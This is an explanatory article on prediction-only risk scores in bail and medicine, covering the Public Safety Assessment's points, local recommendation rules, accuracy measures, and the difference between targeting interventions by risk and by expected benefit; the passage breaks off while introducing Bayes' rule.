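# Prediction-only risk scores and the decisions of judges and clinicians

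## What a prediction-only risk score is

A risk score is a number or category that states how likely a person is to have a specified bad outcome, such as missing a court date or having a stroke. Usually, each of a handful of facts about the person is worth a few points, and the score is the total. Ernest Burgess used this method for parole in the 1920s, scoring prisoners from 0 to 21 on their criminal history and demographics. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes such scores as arguably the most popular kind of predictive model for high-stakes decisions over the century since.

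American courts use these scores mainly to inform a judge's decision about whether to release an arrested person before trial, and on what terms. In a 2019 survey cited in *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023), close to two-thirds of US jurisdictions used a pretrial tool. The summary comes from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts adopt such tools, so it isn't a neutral party.

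A prediction-only risk score tells a judge or doctor a person's risk without advising them what to do about it. The question is whether this information alone improves their decisions. It might, because bail hearings can take only minutes and fatigue doesn't affect a points table. But a judge who learns that a defendant has a 30% risk of missing court must still decide whether that is too high and whether cash bail would reduce it. The judge may also have had a fair idea of the risk already.

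### Building the Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a convenient example because all of its point values are public. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from roughly 750,000 cases in about 300 jurisdictions, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, and many counties in other states use it.

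The PSA covers three possible outcomes while a person is free awaiting trial: a failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. APPR's *How the PSA Works* defines a failure to appear as a missed hearing that leads the court to issue a warrant or respond in a similar way, and it counts even a citation or summons as a new arrest. Arrest isn't quite the same as crime, so someone who offends and is never caught counts as a success, while an innocent person who is arrested counts as a failure.

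Nine facts go in: age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, prior misdemeanor convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, recent failures to appear, older failures to appear, and any past sentence to jail or prison. Race and gender stay out. So does anything the person says in an interview, and so does any juvenile record, since APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) restricts staff to administrative records of adult history. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, set out the points:

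| Fact about the person | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current violent offence, age 21 or over | | | 2 |
| Current violent offence, age 20 or under | | | 3 |
| Another charge still pending when arrested | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Convicted before, of either a misdemeanor or a felony | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior convictions of both kinds (instead of the line above) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
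| One or two prior violent convictions | | 1 | 1 |
| Three or more prior violent convictions | | 2 | 2 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | | 2 | |
| One failure to appear in the past two years | 2 | 1 | |
| Two or more in the past two years | 4 | 2 | |
| Failure to appear more than two years ago | 1 | | |
| Age 22 or younger | | 2 | |

In a hypothetical case, a 21-year-old man is arrested for theft. He has one earlier charge still pending and one misdemeanor conviction that brought no jail time, and he missed one court date last year.

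For failure to appear, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date, for a total of 4 out of 7. A table converts the total to one of six levels, and 4 points is level 4. For new arrest, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. That makes 7 out of 13, which converts to level 5. For violence, he gets 2 points and isn't flagged, because a flag requires at least 4.

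In practice, software calculates the scores. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibit scoring by hand, to avoid errors, and prohibit combining the three results into one number. The judge receives "4, 5, no flag" and the nine facts behind those results.

### The local rule that turns scores into advice

The result "4, 5, no flag" contains no recommendation. APPR says the assessment "does not recommend release, conditions of release, or detention". The recommendation comes from a separate rule, which each jurisdiction writes for itself. Many of the studies call this rule the Decision Making Framework (DMF), and APPR calls its current version the Release Conditions Matrix.

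Dane County, Wisconsin, used a very simple rule during a randomised trial of the PSA. It recommended either cash bail, where the person must deposit money to get out, or a "signature bond", where the person just signs. As Ben-Michael and colleagues describe it, the rule recommended cash bail for anyone with a violence flag, an extradition or one of several serious violent charges, and for anyone with a 5 or higher on either six-level score. For everyone else, it recommended a signature bond. The man of 21 has a 5 for new arrest, so the rule recommends cash bail. At 23 he would not have had the two points for age, so he would have been at level 4 and the recommendation would have been a signature bond.

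The same man would have the same scores in New Jersey, where the recommendation would follow New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024). Most of its twelve steps check the type of charge, and a grid in the middle combines the two six-level scores. If none of the charge checks applies to him, his scores of 4 and 5 lead to a recommendation of release at monitoring level 3, which means a phone call and a face-to-face meeting every other week.

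The differences between places are openly policy choices. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells a local team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and others to decide what goes in every box of the grid. APPR leaves detention out of its model grid because state and federal law govern who is eligible for it, whereas New Jersey's grid has boxes marked "No Release Recommended". Legislators can also set recommendations directly. A New Jersey law of June 2022 required a recommendation of no release for certain gun charges, and New Jersey Courts (2022) revised the framework to match. A person arrested with a machine gun there now gets that recommendation whatever their PSA scores are.

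Counties are easier to compare in Indiana because they share one risk tool. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices* examined the grids of 29 of them and found that the grids differed in structure and supervision options. The grids also gave more weight to the current charge than to the risk score, so a judge who followed the grid would be following the score only in part.

Kentucky's risk score shows how much a recommendation can depend on the cut-off. The tool at the time was a checklist worth up to 24 points, with 0 to 5 counting as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that this covered 90% of cases, while judges had been granting such release in only 32%. A cut-off of 4 points would have matched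 the judges' existing habits, and a cut-off of 2 would have pushed them to be harsher. The predictions are identical under all three cut-offs. Albright calls what the legislature added a "normative mapping" from predictions to actions, and shows that this addition by itself changed judges' decisions.

### A score from medicine

Clinical scores can be even shorter. CHADS2 estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) reproduces the full score. It assigns 1 point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, age 75 or over and diabetes, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A score of 0 corresponds to a 1.9% risk, and the maximum of 6 to 18.2%. A woman of 78 with high blood pressure and diabetes scores 3, which corresponds to a 5.9% risk.

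A panel of experts chose the CHADS2 points, whereas the PSA's developers analysed court records to find the factors that best predicted each outcome. CHADS2 also gives the doctor a probability, while the PSA gives the judge a level from 1 to 6. Neither tool specifies the level of risk at which a doctor should start treatment or a judge should set bail.

Reilly and Evans called a clinical prediction rule "assistive" if it only supplies a probability and "directive" if it also suggests a test or treatment, as *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* recounts. The same equation can be used either way. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation, for example, gives a patient's chance of kidney failure. A doctor can weigh that number along with everything else, or a clinic can adopt a protocol, such as sending everyone above 2% to a kidney specialist, an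 example from *When impact trials are not feasible*. The usual argument for the assistive format, which *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* repeats, is that it leaves more room for clinical judgment.

### Four arrangements

Albright lays the possibilities out on a spectrum, from no reliance on an algorithm to total reliance:

| Arrangement | What the decision maker has | Example |
|---|---|---|
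| No score | The case file and the hearing | Dane County's judge, in the trial cases without the PSA |
| Prediction only | The same, plus a risk score | Kentucky judges before June 2011, who could hear "low", "moderate" or "high" over the phone |
| Prediction with recommendation | The same, plus advice on what to do | Kentucky judges after June 2011 |
| Fixed rule | No discretion; the score settles the outcome | A bail system that released everyone below a cut-off |

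People tend to call all of this "the algorithm", which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that in some cases in the Dane County trial, the judge received three scores, the framework's recommendation and the underlying facts. In the others, the judge received no scores or recommendation, though sometimes a few of the underlying facts. Because the trial compared no score with prediction plus recommendation, it can't isolate how the PSA's scores alone would have affected judges' decisions.

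The line between a prediction and a recommendation is also less clear than it looks in the table. Someone had to decide that 14 points in Kentucky would be labeled "high", and a judge who hears "high risk" over the phone may well take it as a recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) treats this as an implicit recommendation and gives the example of a doctor who reads a high-risk assessment as advice to order a test.

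### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Notation for what would happen under each possible decision helps us judge whether a decision was good. Statisticians call these outcomes potential outcomes. Y is 1 if the bad outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. For the man of 21, Y(0) is 1 if police would arrest him again after the judge let him go on a signature bond, and Y(1) is 1 if they would arrest him again after the judge set cash bail. Both are facts about the same man, but the court will observe only one of them.

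If the judge sets cash bail, Y(0) is never observed, so a judge who detains a harmless person never finds out that the person was harmless. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, treat this as the central difficulty in evaluating judges' decisions. Researchers call it the selective labels problem because the decisions determine which outcomes anyone can check.

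Baseline risk is the probability that Y(0) = 1, the chance of the bad outcome with no intervention. If courts released a hundred people with this man's record on a signature alone and police rearrested 30 of them, his baseline risk would be 30%. A PSA score measures baseline risk only roughly, because its points reflect how people with similar records behaved *while on release*. The data can't include the behaviour of people who stayed in jail, and presumably some of those released were under conditions that lowered their risk.

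The judge has private information, meaning facts about the case that the score doesn't use. The defence lawyer might mention that the man started a job last week and lives with his mother, but neither fact affects his score. APPR lists other information that judges typically have, including the strength of the evidence, the arresting officer's report and input from victims.

In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write the tool's prediction as f(X) and the judge's as g(X, U, ε). X is the recorded facts, U is what only the judge can see (they suggest remorse, or a gang tattoo), and ε is noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's demeanour that predicts little. U improves the judge's prediction and ε worsens it, so a judge who has more information than the tool may or may not predict more accurately.

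We can therefore compare three ways of making a decision: the human alone, the human with the score, and a fixed rule applied to the score alone. People are given scores in the hope of complementarity, where the human with the score does better than either the human or the rule alone. Suppose a judge alone gets 30 of 100 decisions wrong and a fixed cut-off gets 28 wrong. Complementarity would mean that the judge with the score gets fewer than 28 wrong, say 22. If the judge with the score gets 29 wrong, the score has helped the judge, but the court would have made fewer errors by applying the cut-off without a hearing, leaving aside law, fairness and the other purposes of a hearing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool can beat judges at prediction and still fail to improve their decisions when it is used as advice.

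### How accurate the court tools are

The percentage of correct predictions is nearly useless here because the bad outcomes are uncommon. Only 109 of the 1,891 Dane County cases that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed led to new violent criminal activity, so a rule that never flagged anybody would have been right 94% of the time.

Researchers therefore mostly report discrimination, which is how well a score ranks people, and the standard measure of it is the AUC (area under the curve). Pick at random one person who went on to miss court and one who didn't. The AUC is the probability that the first had the higher score:

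AUC = (pairs in which the person with the outcome scored higher) ÷ (all pairs of one person with the outcome and one without)

If 10 people missed court and 10 didn't, there are 100 possible pairs with one person from each group. A score that gives the person who missed court the higher risk in 70 of those pairs has an AUC of 0.7. A coin flip has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

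Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, from the literature up to December 2018. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize the AUCs as ranging from 0.64 to 0.73. In a newer study of the PSA alone, *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, Severson and Ferguson followed 22,387 felony cases in New Mexico between 2017 and 2023 and found somewhat lower AUCs, from 0.58 to 0.69. The violence flag predicted poorly for Black defendants in particular, which seems at odds with APPR's statement that the PSA predicts well across all racial and ethnic groups.

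These numbers are good by the field's own conventions. R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* gives the common labels as "good" from 0.64 and "excellent" from 0.71. Those labels seem generous, since at 0.64, ignoring ties, the tool puts more than a third of pairs in the wrong order. For comparison, a points score that Liu and colleagues built to predict whether a breast lesion is malignant reached 0.85 on patients not used to build it. That result comes from a single dataset, and the problem is easier because a lesion can be examined directly, while a missed court date is still in the future. The court tools do carry information, but they leave plenty of room for a judge to improve on them with good private information or make things worse with bad hunches.

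Most of these tools are traditional statistical sums rather than modern machine learning, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Albright describes the commercial tool COMPAS as a black-box machine learning model with hundreds of inputs, but the reconstruction attempts that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite suggest it is much like a simple weighted sum. The disagreement is hard to settle because the tool's owner publishes little about it. The only advanced machine learning system Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find in real use was at Pennsylvania's parole board. It's not clear that courts would gain much from newer methods, since simulations comparing them with older ones give mixed results. This may be because a few facts about age and criminal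 record don't contain many complicated patterns.

Decision makers also need a score to be calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, and the AUC does not measure this. Of the people given a 10% risk, for example, about 10% should have the outcome. A score that doubled everyone's true risk would give the wrong probabilities but keep the same AUC, because it would still rank people in the same order. Ustun and Rudin use a common summary of calibration, the average gap between predicted and observed risk across everyone scored. They warn that the rounding that makes a score easy to use can spoil its calibration in ways that are hard to repair. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi regret that very few validation studies of criminal justice tools report calibration.

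Where its developers built and tested the PSA, people at level 1 succeeded about 90% of the time, but APPR tells courts adopting the tool that they won't know their own rates until they collect local data. Until then, a judge who sees a 5 for new arrest knows that the defendant ranks as higher risk than people with a 4, but not how many people with a 5 get arrested.

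## The decision rule a risk score implies

Even a perfectly calibrated score would give a judge or doctor only the probability of the bad outcome if nobody intervenes. To decide whether to intervene, they also need to know how much intervening would reduce that probability.

Although a risk score only predicts an outcome, people often act on it by intervening on whoever scores highest. This unstated rule is the score's implied policy. Whether it is a good rule depends on how the effect of the intervention varies from person to person.

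### Why a high score reads as advice

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workflow. Staff flag people whose scores are high enough, and the flag leads to intensive care for a patient or cash bail for a defendant.

There is a sensible, but limited, argument for treating the highest-risk patients first. Treatment can lower a patient's risk of stroke by at most 2 percentage points if that risk is 2%, but by up to 18 points if it is 18%. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021) make this case for preventive treatments in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*. They add that, in practice, there is usually far more data for estimating risk than for estimating benefit, because a good estimate of benefit requires a large randomised trial or something close to one.

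High-risk people have more room to benefit, but they don't always benefit more, because some patients are too ill for a treatment to help them. Battlefield medicine has set priorities both by severity and by expected benefit. Napoleon's surgeon Dominique-Jean Larrey treated the worst wounds first, whereas modern triage gives priority to the people whom treatment would help most. *Triage Score* (Imai, 2026), the slides for a talk on the same project, recounts this history.

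A score can also determine the outcome even when it comes with no advice, and European law now recognises this. The German credit agency SCHUFA gives banks a probability that a customer will repay, and the bank then decides on the loan. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). National Law Review reports that the court treated calculating a score as automated decision-making if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court as observing that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". This test depends more on how the recipient uses the score than on its format. A judge who often departs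 from a score would presumably fall outside the test.

### When intervening is worth it

Let p0 be a person's baseline risk, the probability that Y(0) = 1, and p1 their risk with the intervention, the probability that Y(1) = 1. Let h be the harm from the bad outcome and c the burden of intervening, in the same units. For a drug, c includes the price and side effects, and for bail it includes the hardship to the defendant and the defendant's family.

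If the decision maker does nothing, the expected loss is h × p0. If they intervene, it is h × p1 + c, because the cost of the intervention arises whatever happens afterwards. Intervening is therefore better when

h × p1 + c < h × p0

and moving the terms around gives the decision rule:

h × (p0 − p1) > c

Dividing both sides by h gives p0 − p1 > c/h, so the reduction in risk has to exceed the ratio of cost to harm. If c/h is 0.05, it is worth intervening on up to 20 people to prevent one bad outcome.

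Suppose c/h is still 0.05, with h at 100 and c at 5, and treatment would lower person A's risk from 0.60 to 0.58 and person B's from 0.25 to 0.10. The score ranks A well above B, but only B should get the treatment, because it would lower B's risk by 0.15, which is more than 0.05, and A's by only 0.02.

| Policy | Expected loss, A | Expected loss, B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 60 | 25 | 85 |
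| Treat above a risk of 0.50 (A only) | 63 | 25 | 88 |
| Treat above a risk of 0.20 (both) | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Treat where the reduction exceeds 0.05 (B only) | 60 | 15 | 75 |

No cut-off on the score produces the best policy, because any cut-off low enough to include B also includes A. The cut-off of 0.50 is worse than treating no one, because the money is spent on A, whom the treatment barely helps. A more accurate score wouldn't fix this, since the example already assumes that the score gives both risks exactly.

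Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, set the two kinds of rule side by side. With Y = 1 as the bad outcome, and X as the recorded facts about the person, they are:

- Targeting by risk: intervene if E[Y(0) | X] > t
- Targeting by benefit: intervene if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t

E[ ] is the average among people with the same recorded facts, and t is the cut-off. When a programme has a fixed number of places, the benefit rule gives them to the people whose risk would fall the most. If there were one treatment slot for A and B, the risk rule would give it to A.

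### When a cut-off on risk gives the right answer

Suppose that an intervention removes the same fraction r of everybody's risk. Then p0 − p1 = r × p0, and the rule becomes

p0 > c / (h × r)

If a treatment removes the same fraction of everyone's risk, which researchers call a constant relative effect, the rule becomes a cut-off on baseline risk alone. For example, if c/h is 0.05 and the treatment removes a quarter of everyone's risk, the right cut-off is 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20%. A constant relative effect is the most natural assumption under which a risk score is enough to rank patients. It was far from true for A and B, since the treatment removed about 3% of A's risk and 60% of B's.

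Even then, placing the cut-off requires knowing r, which comes from trials of the treatment. Two large trials of intensive blood pressure treatment gave different estimates of it. Both compared a target for systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) of below 120 with a target of below 140. According to Yadlowsky and colleagues, patients with the lower target in SPRINT had a 25% lower risk of heart attacks, strokes and related events. In ACCORD-BP, which enrolled people with type 2 diabetes, the reduction was 12%, and the margin of error included no effect. If c/h were 0.05, the cut-off would be a risk of 20% using the SPRINT estimate and about 42% using the ACCORD-BP estimate. Two clinics with the same score and the same values could therefore disagree about whether to treat a patient at 30% risk if they relied on different trials.

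A cut-off can work without a constant relative effect, as long as everyone above some level of risk gains more than c/h and nobody below it does. This will be roughly true if benefit rises steadily with risk and people with the same risk get similar benefits. If the intervention lowers everyone's risk by the same number of points, the right policy is to treat everybody or nobody, and the score doesn't help decide whom to treat.

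The harm from intervening, c, also has to be similar for everyone. A week in jail does more harm to a defendant who would lose a job or leave children without care. If a blood thinner is most likely to cause bleeding in the same elderly patients who are most likely to have a stroke, then c rises with p0, and the patient with the highest score may not be the best candidate for the drug.

An intervention can also raise the risk, so that p1 is greater than p0. Then the left side of the rule is negative, and the intervention is not justified even if it has no other downside. A high baseline risk does not prevent the mistake of intervening in such a case, and may make it more tempting.

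### Prediction policy problems

There is a good case that many decisions need only a prediction. Liu and colleagues retell a parable from the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors about a person deciding whether to take an umbrella. The person already knows that an umbrella keeps them dry if it rains and does nothing otherwise, and carrying it doesn't affect the weather. The only thing they don't know is whether it will rain, so a good forecast is enough to decide. Kleinberg and his co-authors call decisions like this prediction policy problems.

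Liu and colleagues contrast the umbrella decision with a doctor's decision about whether to prescribe a drug. The drug is supposed to change the outcome, but the doctor may not know how much it would change it for this patient. The doctor can't learn this from a forecast of how the patient will fare without the drug.

Detention before trial looks like the umbrella example. People in jail can't miss court in the way the PSA counts, and Imai and colleagues define rearrest and failure to appear so that neither can happen in jail. p1 is therefore zero for as long as the detention lasts. The rule then reduces to p0 > c/h, and a calibrated score supplies everything except the values c and h. Koch and Imai (2025) also assume that detention prevents crime in the main bail example of *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, but note that they could relax the assumption.

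It would be a mistake to conclude that the score makes the decision easy.

 

A judge who thinks that weeks in jail are worse than a missed hearing has a c/h above 1. Since no risk can exceed 1, that judge should never detain anyone just to prevent a missed hearing, however high the score. p1 is zero only until the person gets out. A study that counts arrests over two years, as the Utah trial of the PSA did, will include arrests of people whom a judge initially detained, and Liu and colleagues mention that detention itself may cause some later arrests.

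Cash bail is much less like the umbrella, because its effect depends on whether the defendant can pay. Let q be the probability that they can't and so stay in jail. Counting only the period before trial, and treating jail as complete prevention,

p1 = (1 − q) × (risk after paying)

Two men might each have a 30% risk of missing court if released on a signature. If bail is set, the first can't raise the money and stays in jail, so his p1 is zero. Bail prevents him from missing court only by detaining him, so its harms should include his time in jail. The second pays the same afternoon and behaves as he would have anyway, so his p1 is still 30%. The two men have the same score because the PSA includes nothing about money. A third man might come to court because he would otherwise lose the deposit, and the score can't distinguish him from the other two.

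Imai and colleagues point out that the baseline decision, requiring no cash bail, also doesn't guarantee release. A defendant may stay in jail anyway, for example because the arrest broke the terms of an earlier release or because immigration officers want to start deportation proceedings.

A high risk score doesn't by itself show that a defendant would benefit from supervised release. The term covers anything from electronic monitoring to counselling, and Liu and colleagues describe the evidence on it as mixed. Closer surveillance can catch more breaches of the conditions and so make a person's record worse. Cook County, Illinois, for a time used a grid that recommended supervision for people with high enough PSA scores. In estimates that Liu and colleagues report, supervision there reduced missed court dates somewhat more, on average, among people at higher risk, which partially supports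 the cut-off. But the reductions were larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or white Hispanic defendants in the same band of risk, so the score wasn't a reliable guide to who would benefit. Liu and colleagues warn that this exploratory analysis is too thin to base policy on.

When doctors know from trials that a drug removes a similar share of risk in all kinds of patients, prescribing it is close to a prediction problem. Liu and colleagues call an action "sufficient" if it improves outcomes for everybody, and they report a proof that prediction is adequate for targeting only when such an action exists. Their example is a large cash payment to people in Los Angeles County who are about to become homeless. Once acting has a cost, though, helping everyone doesn't seem to be enough. The treatment in the earlier example helped both A and B, and the risk ranking still put the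 wrong person first. The payment has to help so much that differences between people hardly matter, which is how Liu and colleagues describe it.

### Treating by risk and treating by benefit

In *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach...*, Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023) used the two blood pressure trials to examine whether the distinction matters in practice. They pooled 10,672 participants and used a causal forest, a machine learning method that estimates how much a treatment changes each person's risk. They then compared two hypothetical policies, which no doctor used to treat patients. The "high-risk approach" gave intensive treatment to everyone with a systolic pressure of 130 or more. The "high-benefit approach" gave it to everyone whose estimated benefit was above zero.

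Over three years, intensive treatment prevented cardiovascular events in 1.65% of the patients selected by the high-risk approach and 9.36% of those selected by the high-benefit approach. Preventing one event therefore meant treating 61 people under the first approach and 11 under the second. Selecting patients by a conventional risk score instead of blood pressure gave a result similar to that of the high-risk approach. Treating everyone whose Framingham score, a standard estimate of ten-year cardiovascular risk, was at least 20% gave a benefit of 2.23 percentage points.

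The average benefit of 9.4 percentage points for the high-benefit approach is hard to believe. In the pooled trials, 9.3% of patients on standard treatment had an event, compared with 7.7% of those on intensive treatment, an average benefit of about 1.6 points. The high-benefit approach selected 80% of the participants. If they gained 9.4 points on average, the remaining 20% must have *lost* about 30 points. The lower blood pressure target would have had to cause a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event in nearly a third of them within three years. More likely, the model partly learned chance patterns in these patients' outcomes, even though the researchers estimated each person's benefit from a model fitted to other participants. The researchers say the approach needs validation.

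Yadlowsky and colleagues had already run a stricter test on the same two trials. They built each rule on one trial and tested it on the other, so that a rule couldn't score well by fitting a pattern peculiar to one set of patients. They used each rule to rank the patients by priority for treatment, measured how much more the patients above a cut-off benefited than the average patient, and averaged this difference over every possible cut-off. A rule no better than a random order scores zero.

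They tested three rules that ranked patients by risk, including the Framingham score, and two that ranked them by estimated benefit. None of the five did significantly better than a random order in either trial. They also contacted the teams behind two earlier studies that had found predictable differences in benefit, and they discovered problems in the methods or reporting that would tend to invalidate some of those findings.

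These trials give doctors no good evidence that either risk scores or the machine learning alternative can pick out the patients who gain most from intensive treatment. They also don't prove that everyone benefits equally. The margins of error were wide, and the trials enrolled different kinds of patients, so a real pattern in people without diabetes might not carry over to people with it.

With much more data, both approaches can work. Yadlowsky and colleagues repeated the exercise on online advertising, using 320,000 people to build the rules and as many to test them. One rule ranked people by how likely they were to visit the advertiser's site without seeing the advertisement, which is the equivalent of baseline risk. The other ranked them by how much the advertisement would change that likelihood. Both clearly beat a random order. The benefit rule did about 25% better on one measure of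 extra visits, but the two rules did not differ significantly on customers gained. In this setting, ranking people by baseline likelihood was a decent substitute for ranking them by benefit.

In other fields, predicted risk has been a poor guide to who benefits from help. A US programme required unemployed people to attend job services if a model predicted that they would stay on benefits for a long time. Liu and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Black and co-authors, which found that predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. In medicine, *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes work on large health databases from Britain and Japan. Among people with a high genetic risk of heart and metabolic disease, the link between obesity or smoking and disease was mostly no stronger than in other people, and was sometimes weaker. If those links are causal, the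 people at highest genetic risk wouldn't necessarily gain the most from losing weight or quitting smoking.

There are reasons to allocate help by risk even when the people at highest risk don't benefit most. Many people think that help should go to whoever is worst off, and a person facing a year without work has a claim on job services even if someone else would benefit more. Risk is also easier to estimate than benefit, and easier to explain to someone who didn't get a place. The argument from need doesn't apply to cash bail, because bail is a burden and a defendant's high risk doesn't give them a claim to more of it. Liu and colleagues argue that people who think high-risk defendants deserve closer scrutiny should defend that view on moral grounds and not present it as efficiency.

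### Triage scores

Imai and colleagues propose to replace the risk score with an assessment that covers what happens under each decision. They call it a triage score. For a judge choosing between release and cash bail, it starts from the four possible combinations of Y(0) and Y(1), which statisticians call principal strata:

| Stratum | Y(0), Y(1) | What police would do |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0, 0 | Never arrest the person again |
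| Backlash | 0, 1 | Arrest the person again only if the judge sets bail |
| Preventable | 1, 0 | Arrest the person again only if the judge releases them |
| Hopeless | 1, 1 | Arrest the person again either way |

A risk score estimates p0, the combined share of the preventable and the hopeless. It can't distinguish a defendant whom bail would keep out of trouble from one whom bail wouldn't affect. A triage score would give a probability for each of the four strata, and the decision maker would assign a utility (a number for how good or bad the result is) to each decision in each stratum.

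Imai and colleagues use this to show what a rule based on p0 alone assumes. Under such a rule, safe and backlash defendants must have the same utilities, and so must preventable and hopeless ones. After the judge sets bail, a new arrest must therefore count as no worse than no arrest, and after the judge releases someone, it must not matter whether bail would have prevented an arrest.

Some made-up numbers show the consequences. Let a new arrest cost 1 and bail cost 0.2:

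| Stratum | Release | Bail | Bail, under the risk score's equalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Backlash | 0 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Preventable | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Hopeless | −1 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

In the third column, bail only lowers utility for hopeless defendants, since police arrest them anyway. In the last column, bail looks like a large improvement for them because that column omits the arrest that follows it. Averaging over the strata gives the rule p0 − p1 > 0.2 with the full utilities and p0 > 0.2 with the restricted ones. The second rule would be right for detention, where p1 is zero, but using it for cash bail assumes that bail always prevents arrest.

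This criticism applies to a fixed cut-off more than to every judge who reads a score. A judge may have a fair idea of which defendants respond to bail and could combine that with the printed risk, but the score doesn't help identify those defendants.

The four strata also allow for regret. Suppose a judge sets bail and no arrest follows. The bail prevented an arrest if the defendant was preventable, but burdened him needlessly if he was safe. Standard decision theory gives the two cases the same value because the decision and the visible result are the same, but a triage score can give the second case a lower value.

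Nobody can see which stratum a person belongs to. Of 100 defendants with person A's risks, 60 would have a new arrest after release and 58 after bail. The group might consist of 58 hopeless, 2 preventable and 40 safe defendants, or of 18 hopeless, 42 preventable and 40 backlash defendants. Even a perfect randomised trial would produce the same figures, 60 and 58, in both cases, although bail causes 40 people to be arrested in the second case and nobody in the first.

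Imai and colleagues deal with this through a condition called additivity. The utility of a decision must be a sum of two parts, one that depends on the outcome under the decision taken and one that depends on the outcome under the alternative:

utility = u(outcome under this decision) + ũ(outcome under the other decision)

If utility is additive, the two outcomes can't interact, so the average utility depends only on p0 and p1 for each kind of person. Researchers can estimate these without knowing the strata. Koch and Imai prove that additivity is necessary and sufficient for comparing policies in this way. Their proof assumes that decisions are as good as random once researchers account for the recorded facts. This assumption is hard to meet when judges have private information, though in Utah judges decided from paper files that the researchers could also read.

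Additivity rules out some values that people hold. A doctor who follows "do no harm" may think that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. That view isn't additive, because it gives extra weight to one combination of Y(0) and Y(1). The doctor would care a great deal about the difference between the two groups of 100, but couldn't determine from any data on outcomes which group they were dealing with.

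In the simplest setting, the framework also adds less than it first appears to. With two decisions and two outcomes, Koch and Imai show that every additive utility has an equivalent standard one that ranks policies identically. Suppose that the judge counts an extra loss r whenever bail turns out to have been unnecessary. The rule becomes

h × (p0 − p1) > c + r × (1 − p0)

With h at 1, c at 0.2 and r at 0.1, a defendant whose risk would fall from 0.30 to 0.05 with bail no longer qualifies for it, because the reduction of 0.25 is less than the 0.27 now required. The judge would get the same rule by giving a bonus of 0.1 to every release that ends without an arrest, and the court can observe everything that bonus depends on. Regret is a useful way to think about how much unnecessary bail matters, but ordinary utilities can produce any policy that regret does.

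This equivalence can fail with three or more options. Koch and Imai's example is a judge who can release, supervise or detain. Suppose the judge regrets detaining a man whom supervision would have kept out of trouble. Subtracting the same amount from all three options could remove that regret from the utility of detention, but the utility of release would then depend on how supervision would have gone, even though the two are unrelated. Real bail decisions usually involve several options, so the framework could change actual recommendations. More options also make it harder to use. Utah's four options and a single yes-or-no outcome require choosing 8 standard utilities, or 64 if every combination of potential outcomes gets its own value.

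For now, triage scores are a way to evaluate decisions, not a tool a court could adopt. Imai and colleagues state that they don't develop a score for any particular setting or discuss how to do so. Imai's slides list a randomised trial of an optimal triage score as "in planning".

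## How judges and clinicians combine a score with their own information

A judge who reads "4, 5, no flag" has usually already formed an opinion of the defendant from the arrest report and the list of past cases. How much the score should change that opinion depends on how accurate the score is, how good the judge's own information is, and how much the two overlap.

### Combining two pieces of evidence

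Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.25 (20 to 80). Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the evidence is among people who go on to have the outcome as among people who don't.

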